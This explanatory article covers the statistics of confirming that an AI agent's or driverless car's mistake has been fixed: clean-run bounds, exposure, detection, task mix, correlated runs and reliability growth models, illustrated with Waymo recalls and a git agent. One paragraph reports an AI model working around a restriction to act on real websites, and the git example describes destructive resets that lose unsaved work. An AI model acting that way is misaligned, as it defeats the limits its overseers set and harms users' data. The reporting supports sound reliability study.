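An agent needs a clean run of 299 opportunities to rule out an error rate of 1%. The time this takes depends on its *exposure*, the number of opportunities that arise in a given period. An agent that meets the situation 200 times a day gets there in a day and a half, while one that meets it four times a week needs about 75 weeks. Dividing the required clean run by the exposure gives the wait:

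| Exposure | To rule out 5% | To rule out 1% | To rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 a day | 7 hours | 1.5 days | 15 days |
| 20 a day | 3 days | 15 days | 5 months |
| 4 a week | 15 weeks | 75 weeks | 14 years |
| 1 a month | 5 years | 25 years | 250 years |

Busy agents are much easier to check only if the limit is a rate per opportunity. An error rate of 1% means two failures a day for the busiest agent in the table, and one every 25 weeks for the agent with four opportunities a week. If the owner instead wants fewer than one failure a year, the time version of the rule of three requires three clean years from both agents. The busy agent collects evidence faster, but its limit per opportunity is stricter by the same factor, at about one failure in 73,000.

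The owner should measure exposure after the correction, because the correction can change it. An agent with a rule against hard resets might start avoiding the git operations that tend to get stuck. That protects the notes, but if broken git states fall from 20 a month to five, the wait for 299 opportunities grows from 15 months to five years. Some situations are also seasonal, so an agent corrected on how it closes the yearly accounts could go 11 months without an opportunity to repeat the mistake.

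### When nobody has counted the opportunities

Logs often contain the opportunities, but reading them all would take too long. Suppose the git owner has 1,000 saved sessions since the correction and knows of no lost text in any of them. They read 100 at random and find that 20 included a broken git state with uncommitted work. The best estimate is 200 opportunities in total, which would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate.

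That bound is too low, because the sample may have contained more of these sessions than usual by chance. The owner can allow for this by using a lower limit on the number of opportunities. Either this limit or the bound on the failure rate could be wrong, so the owner splits the 5% allowance for error equally between them. At 97.5% confidence, at least 127 of the 1,000 sessions (12.7%) included an opportunity. If the agent never repeated the mistake in those 127, the 97.5% upper bound on its failure rate is 2.9%, nearly twice the first answer.

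Sometimes the number of opportunities depends on a fact the owner doesn't know. Suppose the agent had 550 opportunities if a nightly job was running and 50 if it wasn't, and the owner thinks the two are equally likely. Using the average of 300 would give an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. But an agent with a 1% error rate would get through 50 opportunities without failing 61% of the time, and through 550 only 0.4% of the time. Overall, it would have a clean record about 30% of the time, well above the 5% the bound is supposed to allow. The error rate that brings this chance down to 5% is 4.5%. Averaging the counts gives too low a bound because it overlooks how easily an unreliable agent could get through only 50 opportunities without failing. An owner who doesn't want to guess whether the job was running can use the smaller count, which gives a bound of 5.8%.

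### Failures that nobody notices

A failure only ends the clean run if someone notices it. Let *d* be the *detection probability*, the chance that a failure which occurs is noticed and recorded. Each opportunity then produces a recorded failure with probability *p* × *d*, where *p* is the error rate, and the clean-run equation becomes:

(1 − *pd*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*))/*d*

For long runs this is about 3/(*nd*). The exact figures are:

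| Detection probability | Upper bound after 299 apparently clean opportunities | Clean run needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 332 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1,497 |
| 5% | 20% | 5,990 |

Missed failures matter most when the run is short. If the git owner would notice half of all losses, a clean run of 20 gives an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate. If the owner would notice fewer than about one loss in seven, the run can't rule out an agent that fails every time.

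Planting failures, suggested earlier for testing the log, can also be used to estimate the detection probability. If the owner's usual checks find all 20 planted losses, the detection probability is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. If they find 14 of the 20, it is at least 49%, with the same confidence. The planted losses have to resemble real ones, because a missing chapter is much easier to notice than two missing lines.

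Mistakes can also take time to notice. If people usually take two weeks to notice missing text, the last two weeks of a month with no reported mistakes are weak evidence of a fix, and the owner should leave them out of the count for now.

A falling detection probability looks like a successful fix. Suppose the owner checks the folder after every session while the mistake is fresh, and catches 90% of losses. A few months later they check only occasionally and catch 30%. Recorded losses per opportunity will fall by two thirds even if the agent hasn't improved. Publicity can have the opposite effect, because people who have just read about a failure start looking for more.

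### Waymo's school-bus fix

Missing figures for exposure and detection are central to a public dispute over Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. In autumn 2025, its cars began slowing or stopping for school buses and then driving past while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arms were still out. Waymo gave its account of the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

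Waymo's software had for some time included features to stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

In the first event that Waymo later linked to this defect, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm went back in. Waymo found this through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. Between 25 September and 14 November there were 12 citations that Waymo connected to the defect. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a higher rate of such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting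 for the next regular release, and all 3,067 affected vehicles received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall in December and reported no collisions.

The regulator, NHTSA, had meanwhile opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident, but investigators judged that similar ones had very likely happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that mileage, a single report more plausibly meant that other incidents had gone undetected than that the mistake was rare.

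More reports came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo. At least five of them happened after Waymo said it had issued an update, according to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*. The fix went out in stages and some of the cars may not have had it yet, so those five aren't clear evidence that it failed. But the district also reported an incident on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the fix, and two more on 12 and 14 January 2026. In a statement quoted by Shepardson (2025), *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, Waymo said at the time only that it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance".

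### Whether the January incident was the same mistake

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the 12 January incident. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car sent a question to a human remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

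Whether this was a recurrence depends on how we define the mistake, as with the lost notes in the git example. The November fix was meant to stop the software from driving on because the car seemed to be in a bus's way. On 12 January the car waited, then drove on after a person gave a wrong answer. This was a different mistake if we define it by its cause, but the same one if we define it by the danger to a child crossing the road.

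NHTSA used the broader definition in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions it sent to Waymo on 3 December. It asked about any case in which a car passed a school bus that had its stop arm extended. It defined the system under investigation to include parts "on or off the vehicle", and its first question was about the role of remote assistance. The broader definition suits a safety regulator, but Waymo's engineers also need the narrower one, because the two causes have different opportunities to produce a mistake. For the January mistake, an opportunity is an occasion when a car sends an assistant a question about a bus. Thousands of encounters without such a question would provide no evidence of how often assistants answer wrongly.

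Even a complete fix for the August defect might not have stopped all the passes. Waymo found the defect while investigating an increase in their rate, which suggests that its cars had sometimes passed stopped buses before the August release too. Removing the defect would return the rate to that earlier level.

### What "most incidents came after the fix" can show

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a recall solved the problem it was meant to solve. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the query's opening document marks both the manufacturer's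 count and the total as confidential, and lists eight citations from the Austin district separately.

But there was much more time for incidents after the fix than before it. Austin's school calendar gives a rough measure of the difference. The defective release was in wide use for about 40 school days, from mid-September to 17 November 2025, and another 164 school days passed before NHTSA opened the query. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate per school day, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. A bare majority would fit a rate that had fallen by about three quarters.

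However, this assumes that NHTSA counted incidents until November 2026. If its count ended in January, the period after the fix had only 37 school days, slightly fewer than the period before it, so a majority of incidents after the fix would mean that the rate hadn't fallen at all. A majority is therefore consistent with either a large improvement or none, and we would need the confidential counts and their dates to tell which. The query contains no finding that the fix failed.

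### How much of the quiet period had school buses in it

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". By November that was more than seven months, but for much of that time there were no school buses to pass. Austin ISD's *2025–2026 Calendar* and its *2026–2027 Calendar*, also from Austin ISD, the city's independent school district, show which days had classes:

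| Period | Calendar days | School days |
|---|---|---|
| After the fix, up to the 1 December incident | 13 | 4 |
| From then up to the 12 January incident | 41 | 18 |
| 1 April to 28 May 2026 | 58 | 40 |
| 29 May to 17 August 2026 | 81 | 0 |
| 18 August to 6 November 2026 | 81 | 53 |

The first row is an example of a misleading wait. Almost two weeks passed between the end of the rollout and the next reported incident, but that time included the week-long fall break, so the incident came on only the fifth school day.

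The last three rows together cover the period since March, in which 93 of 220 days, or 42%, were school days. Buses are out for only part of those days. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were traveling, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to All Global News' *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Those hours on 93 days add up to about 760 of the 5,280 hours in the period, or 14%.

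Going 93 school days without a citation is still informative. Waymo received 12 citations in roughly 40 school days with the defective release. At that rate it would have received about 28 more in the next 93, and the chance of receiving none would be practically zero. So if Waymo's statement is complete and a violation is about as likely to be cited as before, the cars now commit far fewer violations than they did in autumn 2025.

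The same 93 days can't show that the problem is gone. With no citations in that time, the 95% upper bound is about 3/93, or 0.032 citations per school day. Austin ISD's *Board of Trustees approve 2025-26, 2026-27 school calendars* lists 169 days of classes a year, so the record is compatible with up to about five citations per school year. These figures simplify by applying Austin's calendar to every city where Waymo operates.

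The limit on passes is also higher than the limit on citations, because a pass leads to a citation only if someone sees or records it, identifies the car and decides to issue one. The bus in the 12 January incident had cameras for recording vehicles that fail to stop, but even recorded passes don't always lead to citations. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district's count had reached 20 by early January, while Waymo's recall filing listed 12 citations. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Waymo included only citations that it linked to the August defect. The limit rises to about 11 passes per school year if half of all passes lead to a citation, and to about 27 if one in five does.

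School days are also a crude measure of exposure. Austin's district cut back its buses in August 2026, moving high school students to central stops and ending service for two schools, according to Axios' *Austin's back-to-school guide* (2026). That probably means fewer stopped buses per day than in spring, but Waymo's fleet has grown, so there are more cars to encounter them. Miles driven are no better as a measure. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA cited in 2025, the fleet would have covered more than 60 million miles since March, but it encountered few school buses when driving at night or in July.

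In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, how Waymo first learned of each incident, and whether each one led to a citation. The first answer would supply *n*, and the other two would help to estimate *d*. Suppose Waymo's cars met stopped buses 10,000 times in the quiet period, and monitoring that would catch every pass found none. The upper bound on the pass rate would then be 0.03% per encounter. With 500 encounters, it would be 0.6%. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, so the company may well be able to report how often its cars pass stopped buses, which would be much more useful than the number of citations.

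### When a restriction removes the opportunities

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service around schools. If Waymo had agreed, its cars would have encountered hardly any school buses in Austin, and the citations there would probably have stopped. The suspension would have protected students, but the lack of citations would not have shown whether the software fix worked.

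If the situation never arises, an agent is certain to have a clean record whatever its error rate *p*, because (1 − *p*)⁰ is always 1. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore 100%, and an owner who uses Bayes' theorem should end the period with the same beliefs they had at the start.

Waymo's freeway driving in 2026 shows why time without a repeated mistake shouldn't count while an agent is restricted from the situation in which it made the mistake. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had put some operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began updating the software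 on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

For the 37 days from 19 May to 25 June, the restriction limited the chances to repeat the mistake, and for most of that time the updated software didn't exist. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, still described the remedy as under development. The count of mistake-free driving for the new software could only begin when cars that had it returned to freeways.

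Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. None of these incidents involved a collision or injury. As long as the cars stay off freeways, there will be no new freeway incidents, however badly the current software handles cones.

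The update of 6 November also shows that an attempt to reduce exposure can fail, so an owner who relies on a restriction needs to check that the situation has stopped arising.

A clean record is harder to interpret when a restriction removes only some of the opportunities for the mistake. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software could slow a car for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. By 20 April, all of them had an interim update that changed their maps and tightened the weather limits on where and when they could drive, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The final remedy was still in development in May. Under those limits, a car could still meet a flooded road, for example after a sudden storm or a burst pipe, so a clean record would be some evidence of a fix. But only the floods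 that the cars met would count, and a dry summer would make those even rarer.

AI developers face the same problem when they restrict their agents. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. An agent without internet access can't act on real websites, so if Claude takes no such actions in later evaluations, that isn't evidence that it has become less likely to take them.

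A restriction that blocks the harmful action but not the situation that leads to it can leave some evidence. If an agent with no connection tries to reach an outside site, a log of failed connections will record the attempt, just as the hook in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository recorded blocked force-pushes. The owner can then count attempts instead of completed actions, and a long run without an attempt would be informative. This works only if the agent would behave the same way with a working connection. An agent that learns early in a session that it is offline may never try, and its clean log would be as uninformative as Waymo's freeway record.

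## What if the mix of tasks changes?

A clean run is evidence only about work like the work in the run. Suppose the git owner now has 300 clean opportunities, which put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1%. In 285 of them the agent got stuck in a merge, which combines two lines of work. In the other 15 it got stuck in a cherry-pick, which copies a single commit from one line of work to another. The owner then starts maintaining an old version of the project alongside the new one. Fixes have to go into both, so cherry-picks become half of all opportunities. The agent and the rule haven't changed, but the 1% bound no longer holds.

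### The operational profile

Reliability engineers use an *operational profile* to describe how people use a system. It lists all the system's operations and the probability of each. John Musa and two coauthors introduced the idea in 1987, and Musa wrote an article about it for *IEEE Software* in 1993. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) wrote that the original purpose was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect real use.

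Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, describes an AT&T service that forwarded phone calls. Fax calls made up 17% of its operations, so they got 85 of its 500 test cases. Musa found that each operation's share was usually easy to estimate from an earlier release, a similar system or the product's business case, and thought that even a rough estimate was far better than none. An agent's owner can often get each task's share from the task log.

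The profile gives the overall error rate as a sum:

overall rate = share₁ × rate₁ + share₂ × rate₂ + …

The overall failure rate can therefore change a lot while the rate for each type of task stays the same. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. It would fail 13% of the time for a user with 90% of their questions from the first set and 10% from the second, and 41% of the time for a user with the opposite mix.

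Zhao also cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent fewer failures than fixing one that causes a failure every five years. But these intervals depend on how the software is used. If it starts receiving more of the inputs that trigger a "5,000-year" fault, failures from that fault could become common.

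### What the clean run shows about the rare tasks

The git owner has a clean run of 15 cherry-picks, which gives an upper bound of 18% on its error rate for that task. An agent that never failed on merges but lost text in 18% of cherry-picks would still have a 5% chance of producing the same record. That agent's overall error rate would be 0.9% under the old mix and 9% if cherry-picks were half the work. The 9% figure is the worst overall rate for the new mix that is consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

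Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a general formula. They were working on software that shuts down nuclear reactors, where engineers test many kinds of emergency but can't be sure how often each will occur. If *nᵢ* is the number of clean opportunities of type *i* and *qᵢ* is its error rate, the chance of a clean record is at most about:

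e^−(*n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + …)

For this to be at least 5%, the sum in brackets, which is the expected number of failures, can't be more than about 3. The overall rate is highest when all three expected failures belong to the type with the largest share of future work relative to its number of clean opportunities. The bound is therefore:

3 × the largest value of (new share / clean opportunities)

For cherry-picks, the approximation gives 3 × 0.5/15, or 10%, slightly above the exact 9%. It is less accurate for a type with few clean opportunities.

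Bishop and Povyakalo also express the loss as a smaller number of "relevant" tests. The share of cherry-picks has grown tenfold, from 5% to 50%, so the 300 opportunities now count as only 30 relevant tests. Those 30 are the 15 cherry-picks and 15 of the merges, and the other 270 merges no longer count.

### Four ways to allow for a new mix

The owner could count each type separately, reweight the old results, calculate the worst case or test the rare type on purpose:

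| Remedy | Result in the example | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate counts | Bounds of 1.05% for merges and 18% for cherry-picks | A long wait for every rare type | Each type has a single error rate |
| Reweighting | Best estimate of 3.1% | A log that records task types, and a prior if there were no failures | The new shares are known |
| Worst-case bound | 9% | Most of the evidence on common tasks | The owner knows how large each share could become |
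| Extra tests of rare types | Back to 1% after 135 more clean cherry-picks | Building and running the replays | The replays resemble real cherry-picks |

Separate counts for merges and cherry-picks remain valid however the mix changes, but they take a long time. About one of the owner's 20 opportunities a month used to be a cherry-pick, so a clean run of 299 cherry-picks would have taken 25 years. Under the new mix, it would take two and a half years. If both bounds have to hold at once, splitting the 5% allowance for error between them raises the bound to 1.3% for merges and 22% for cherry-picks.

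Reweighting means multiplying each task type's old error rate by its new share and adding the results. If there were no failures, every old rate is zero, so the reweighted rate is also zero whatever the new shares are. Using a uniform prior for each type's error rate avoids this. It gives estimates of 0.35% for merges and 5.9% for cherry-picks, for a weighted average of 0.6% under the old mix and 3.1% under the new one. These are estimates, not upper bounds, and the cherry-pick figure depends heavily on the prior.

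Reweighting and the worst-case bound also assume that the error rate for each type of task has stayed the same. The old cherry-picks may have moved small fixes between nearly identical versions. As the two versions diverge, cherry-picks will cause bigger conflicts, and 15 easy ones will be little evidence of how the agent handles those. The owner could split cherry-picks into easy and hard ones, but then each type would have even fewer clean opportunities.

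Extra tests are often the easiest remedy for an owner who can build replays. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate the number of extra tests by multiplying the original total by the possible increase in the share, which here gives 300 × 0.45, or 135. In their example, 3,000 tests without a failure cover five kinds of emergency, with only six tests of the rarest kind, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest kind's share rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that kind lowers it to 0.22%. Adding 300 tests of every kind keeps it at 0.1% even if the share of any one kind rises by ten percentage points.

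An owner who deliberately tests rare tasks more often than they occur in real use has to weight the results by each task's share of that use, as Zhao points out. Suppose the agent fails three of 150 cherry-picks and none of 285 merges. It fails 0.7% of the combined tests, but its estimated error rate is 0.1% if cherry-picks are 5% of the work and 1% if they are half.

The share of each task in the new mix may be uncertain. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested three models that read the official hazard warnings for chemicals, and a system that took the models' majority vote. They first assumed that 20% of future chemicals would have only one warning. When they allowed any share from 5% to 35%, the range of possible failure rates for the voting system widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about the mix therefore mattered, but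 less than uncertainty about the models.

Sometimes the new mix looks easier than the old one. In the winter-to-summer example described earlier, the share of difficult driving situations fell from 14% to 9%, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues based their confidence that summer was no worse than winter on that fall. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 clean winter ones raised the assessor's minimum confidence that the summer target was met from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving would have added little, because the remaining doubt was about whether winter results apply in summer.

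### When 300 opportunities count for fewer

All these bounds assume that opportunities are independent, but often they aren't, as when one long session contains several broken git states. Nearly identical tasks tend to succeed or fail together, and one user's requests reflect the same habits, files and instructions. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses with such shared features can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

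Statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the dependent ones. For *n* opportunities in equal groups of *m*, it is:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between two results from the same group. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the owner's 300 opportunities came from 30 sessions of ten, and *ρ* is 0.5. The effective sample size is 300/5.5, or about 55, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to 5.3%. If *ρ* is 1, the effective sample size is 30 and the bound is 9.5%. The formula was designed for averages, and it overstates the bound for a clean run.

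A clean run can't show what *ρ* is, because all its results are the same. The owner has to estimate it from other tasks on which the agent sometimes fails. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, provide suitable data. They ran three versions of GPT-5.6 twice on each of 87 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with identical instructions both times. Depending on the version, between 16 and 19 tasks passed exactly once:

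| Model version | Passed both times | Passed once | Failed both times | Passed once if all runs were independent | Estimated *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 44 | 16 | 27 | 42 | 0.6 |
| Terra | 48 | 16 | 23 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Sol | 56 | 19 | 12 | 32 | 0.4 |

The fifth column shows how many tasks would pass exactly once if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The actual numbers were about half that, because some tasks were easy for the model and others were hard, so Agarwal and Jain treated tasks, not attempts, as the independent units. They cofounded a company that sells add-on rules for agents, but these runs didn't use the rules.

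With a *ρ* of 0.6, running 30 replays ten times each gives about as much information as 47 independent replays, and the upper bound on the error rate is 6.2%. These figures are rough because a particular rare mistake could be more or less correlated across repeat runs than overall success is.

In the same data, individual results still vary a lot. When one attempt at a task passed, the other failed about 15% of the time.

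Treating repeated runs as independent can make a model's failure rate seem much more precisely known than it is. Tunctürk and colleagues made 267 usable calls to their three models, but on only nine chemicals, so they put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. The best model, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes in 90 calls. When they treated every call as independent, the upper estimate of its failure rate was 3.6%. When they counted each chemical once, it was 33.5%, and they could no longer tell whether GPT-5-mini was more reliable than the vote among all three models.

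Even a weak correlation matters if all the opportunities belong to one group. Suppose all 300 come from one user and *ρ* is only 0.05. The effective sample size is then 19, and the upper bound is about 15%. By this formula, any number of opportunities from that user counts as at most 1/*ρ*, or 20, independent ones. Adding a few users with different habits would help more than watching the same user for another year.

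### Why long clean runs are common when the rate varies

Suppose a company runs the same agent for many customers, with an average error rate of 1%. If every customer has that rate, about 5% of them will have no failures in 300 opportunities. But if half have a rate of 0.1% and half have a rate of 1.9%, 37% will have none. The chance of having no failures is 74% for a low-rate customer and 0.3% for a high-rate customer.

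The average chance of a clean run goes up because a lower failure rate can raise it by more than a higher rate can reduce it. At a rate of 1%, the chance is already only 5%, so a higher rate can reduce it by at most five percentage points, while a lower one can raise it by as much as 95. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, prove that for any given average rate, uncertainty about the true rate makes a clean run more likely. Forecasting from the average alone will therefore be too pessimistic, which is usually the safer error.

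The result is less reassuring for someone estimating the average failure rate from one clean record. A customer with 300 clean opportunities has good reason to think their own failure rate is low, but the agent could still be failing often for customers who give it different work. It could also start failing often for that customer if their own mix of tasks changes.

### If successes tend to follow successes

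Opportunities can also depend on the ones just before them. In the 2022 work described earlier, Salako and Zhao allowed for this with a model in which *p* is the overall error rate and *λ* is the chance that one failure is followed by another. If *λ* equals *p*, the results are independent. If it is higher, failures come in clusters, with long quiet stretches between them. The chance of a clean run of *n* is:

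(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*p*/(1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻¹

For an agent with an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of 300 clean opportunities | Clean run needed to rule out a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 22% | 591 |
| 90% | 73% | 2,956 |
| 100% | 99% | No length is enough |

In the last row, every result copies the first. This extreme case is why confidence falls in Salako and Zhao's results. Their analysis used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, taken from a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant. Doubts about the opposite pattern, in which a failure makes the next one less likely, had no visible effect on the results. An assessor who has seen no failures therefore needs to worry mainly about clustering.

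Reactor engineers can reduce this problem because the protection system normally resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. An agent's owner can do something similar by starting each replay in a new session with the agent's original memory restored. In ordinary use, the owner can count sessions instead of individual opportunities. This gives a looser bound but doesn't require the opportunities within a session to be independent.

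### Wording and task length are part of the mix

Two requests for the same thing can have different error rates, so the mix includes how people phrase requests as well as what they ask for. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero for the models that allowed it. The agents still often succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. Across runs, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions but in a different order.

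Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats of the data that tools returned. Most models handled the tool failures and format changes well, but rewording lowered the success rate of many of them. So the git owner's 300 clean opportunities with one person's instructions may not carry over to a colleague's requests for the same work in different words. The owner could easily check this by having several people write the requests for the replays.

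Task length can matter too, depending on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on tasks that would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours, giving partial credit for unfinished work. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. A coding agent's record on short tasks is therefore poor evidence about long ones, and its owner should count short and long tasks separately. Length may matter much less for an agent that processes documents.

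## What can be concluded when the agent keeps being changed?

A clean run is evidence about the agent that produced it, which may have changed since. Suppose the git owner has seen 299 opportunities in a row without the mistake, but edited the instruction file several times during that run, and the provider replaced the model 20 opportunities ago. If the error rate varied between versions, the 1% bound applies only to the average rate over the whole run. In the worst case, the earlier versions had an error rate of zero and the newest has a rate of 13.9%, the bound for a clean run of 20 alone.

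*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that an update can also reach a long-running agent mid-task. One session may therefore mix two versions, so the log needs to record the version as well as the date at each opportunity to repeat the mistake.

If we restart the count after every change, the bound for an agent that changes every 20 opportunities will never fall below 13.9%. An agent that writes lessons into its own memory may change even more often. Engineers had the same problem with prototypes that they modified after every failure, so they developed *reliability growth models*, which fit a trend to the failure times across successive fixes and estimate the current failure rate from the end of the trend.

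### Fitting a power law to the failures

In 1964, Duane reported a pattern in development tests of aircraft accessories. Plotted against total test time, with both axes logarithmic, the total number of failures rose in roughly a straight line. Reliability growth modeling began with this observation, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US military uses such models. A straight line on that kind of plot is a power law:

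*N*(*t*) = *λt*^β

*N*(*t*) is the number of failures up to time *t*, *λ* sets the scale and *β* sets the trend. The failure rate is constant if *β* is 1 and falls over time if *β* is below 1. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains that Duane's version is deterministic. In 1974, Crow turned it into a probability model in which *N*(*t*) is the expected number of failures. AMSAA, a US Army analysis agency, popularized Crow's version, so engineers call it the Crow-AMSAA model.

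The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, *λβt*^(β−1). For *n* failures at times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ and observation up to time *T*, these values make the record most likely:

*β* = *n* / (ln(*T*/*t*₁) + … + ln(*T*/*t*ₙ))

*λ* = *n* / *T*^β

current rate = *nβ*/*T*

Suppose an agent lost unsaved text at opportunities 10, 30, 80, 200 and 450. After each loss the owner changed something, such as widening a rule or a hook. The agent has now reached opportunity 1,000 without another loss. The five values of ln(1,000/opportunity) add up to 13.05, so *β* is 5/13.05, or 0.38, and the current rate is 5 × 0.38/1,000, or about 0.19%. If the rate had been constant, five failures would come this early only about 0.4% of the time, so the agent has probably improved.

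The last 550 clean opportunities give a 95% upper bound of about 0.0054 (0.54%), nearly three times the growth model's figure. But one is a best estimate and the other is an upper bound. Comparing like with like makes the difference much smaller:

| What the owner assumes | Best estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None of the corrections changed the rate | 0.50% | 1.0% |
| The rate has been constant since the fifth correction | 0.18% | 0.54% |
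| The rate has followed a power law throughout | 0.19% | 0.44% |

The second estimate uses a uniform prior, and the last bound uses priors that treat all orders of magnitude as equally likely.

The growth model gives a lower bound because it assumes that the failure rate has followed one smooth curve from the start, so the early failures are evidence about the current rate. That assumption is doubtful here because the fitted curve falls from 0.31% just after the fifth correction to 0.19%, although nobody changed the agent in between. The National Research Council lists this as a theoretical problem with the power law, since real improvements happen in steps, when someone changes the design.

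With only five failures, the estimate also depends on how the owner fits the curve. ReliaSoft's *Unbiasing Beta for the Crow-AMSAA (NHPP) Model* notes that the standard estimate of *β* tends to be too high, especially in small samples. The usual correction multiplies *β* by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which lowers the current rate to 0.15%. Fitting a straight line to the five failures on Duane's plot gives 0.32%, because the line ignores the 550 clean opportunities after the last failure.

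### What other models assume about a fix

The power law doesn't describe what a fix does. Three well-known software models do, and they disagree.

In the Jelinski-Moranda model (1972), a program starts with *N* faults, each adding the same amount *φ* to the failure rate. Every failure reveals one fault, which the programmers remove perfectly. After *i* fixes, the rate is *φ*(*N* − *i*).

In the Goel-Okumoto model (1979), the number of faults is also finite, but uncertain. The expected number of failures by time *t* is *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)), where *a* is the expected total and *b* is the rate at which each fault appears. The failure rate therefore falls exponentially toward zero as fewer faults remain to be found.

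The Littlewood-Verrall model (1973) allows for a fix to make a program less reliable. After each fix, it draws a new failure rate at random from a distribution that usually shifts downward each time, so the new rate is probably lower than the old one but can be higher. This seems the most realistic assumption for agents, because a new rule can conflict with an old one or push it out of the context.

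The same five failures give very different answers:

| Model | What a fix does | Estimated current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crow-AMSAA | Nothing specific; the rate falls along a smooth curve | 0.19% |
| Goel-Okumoto | Removes one of a finite but uncertain number of faults | 0.005% |
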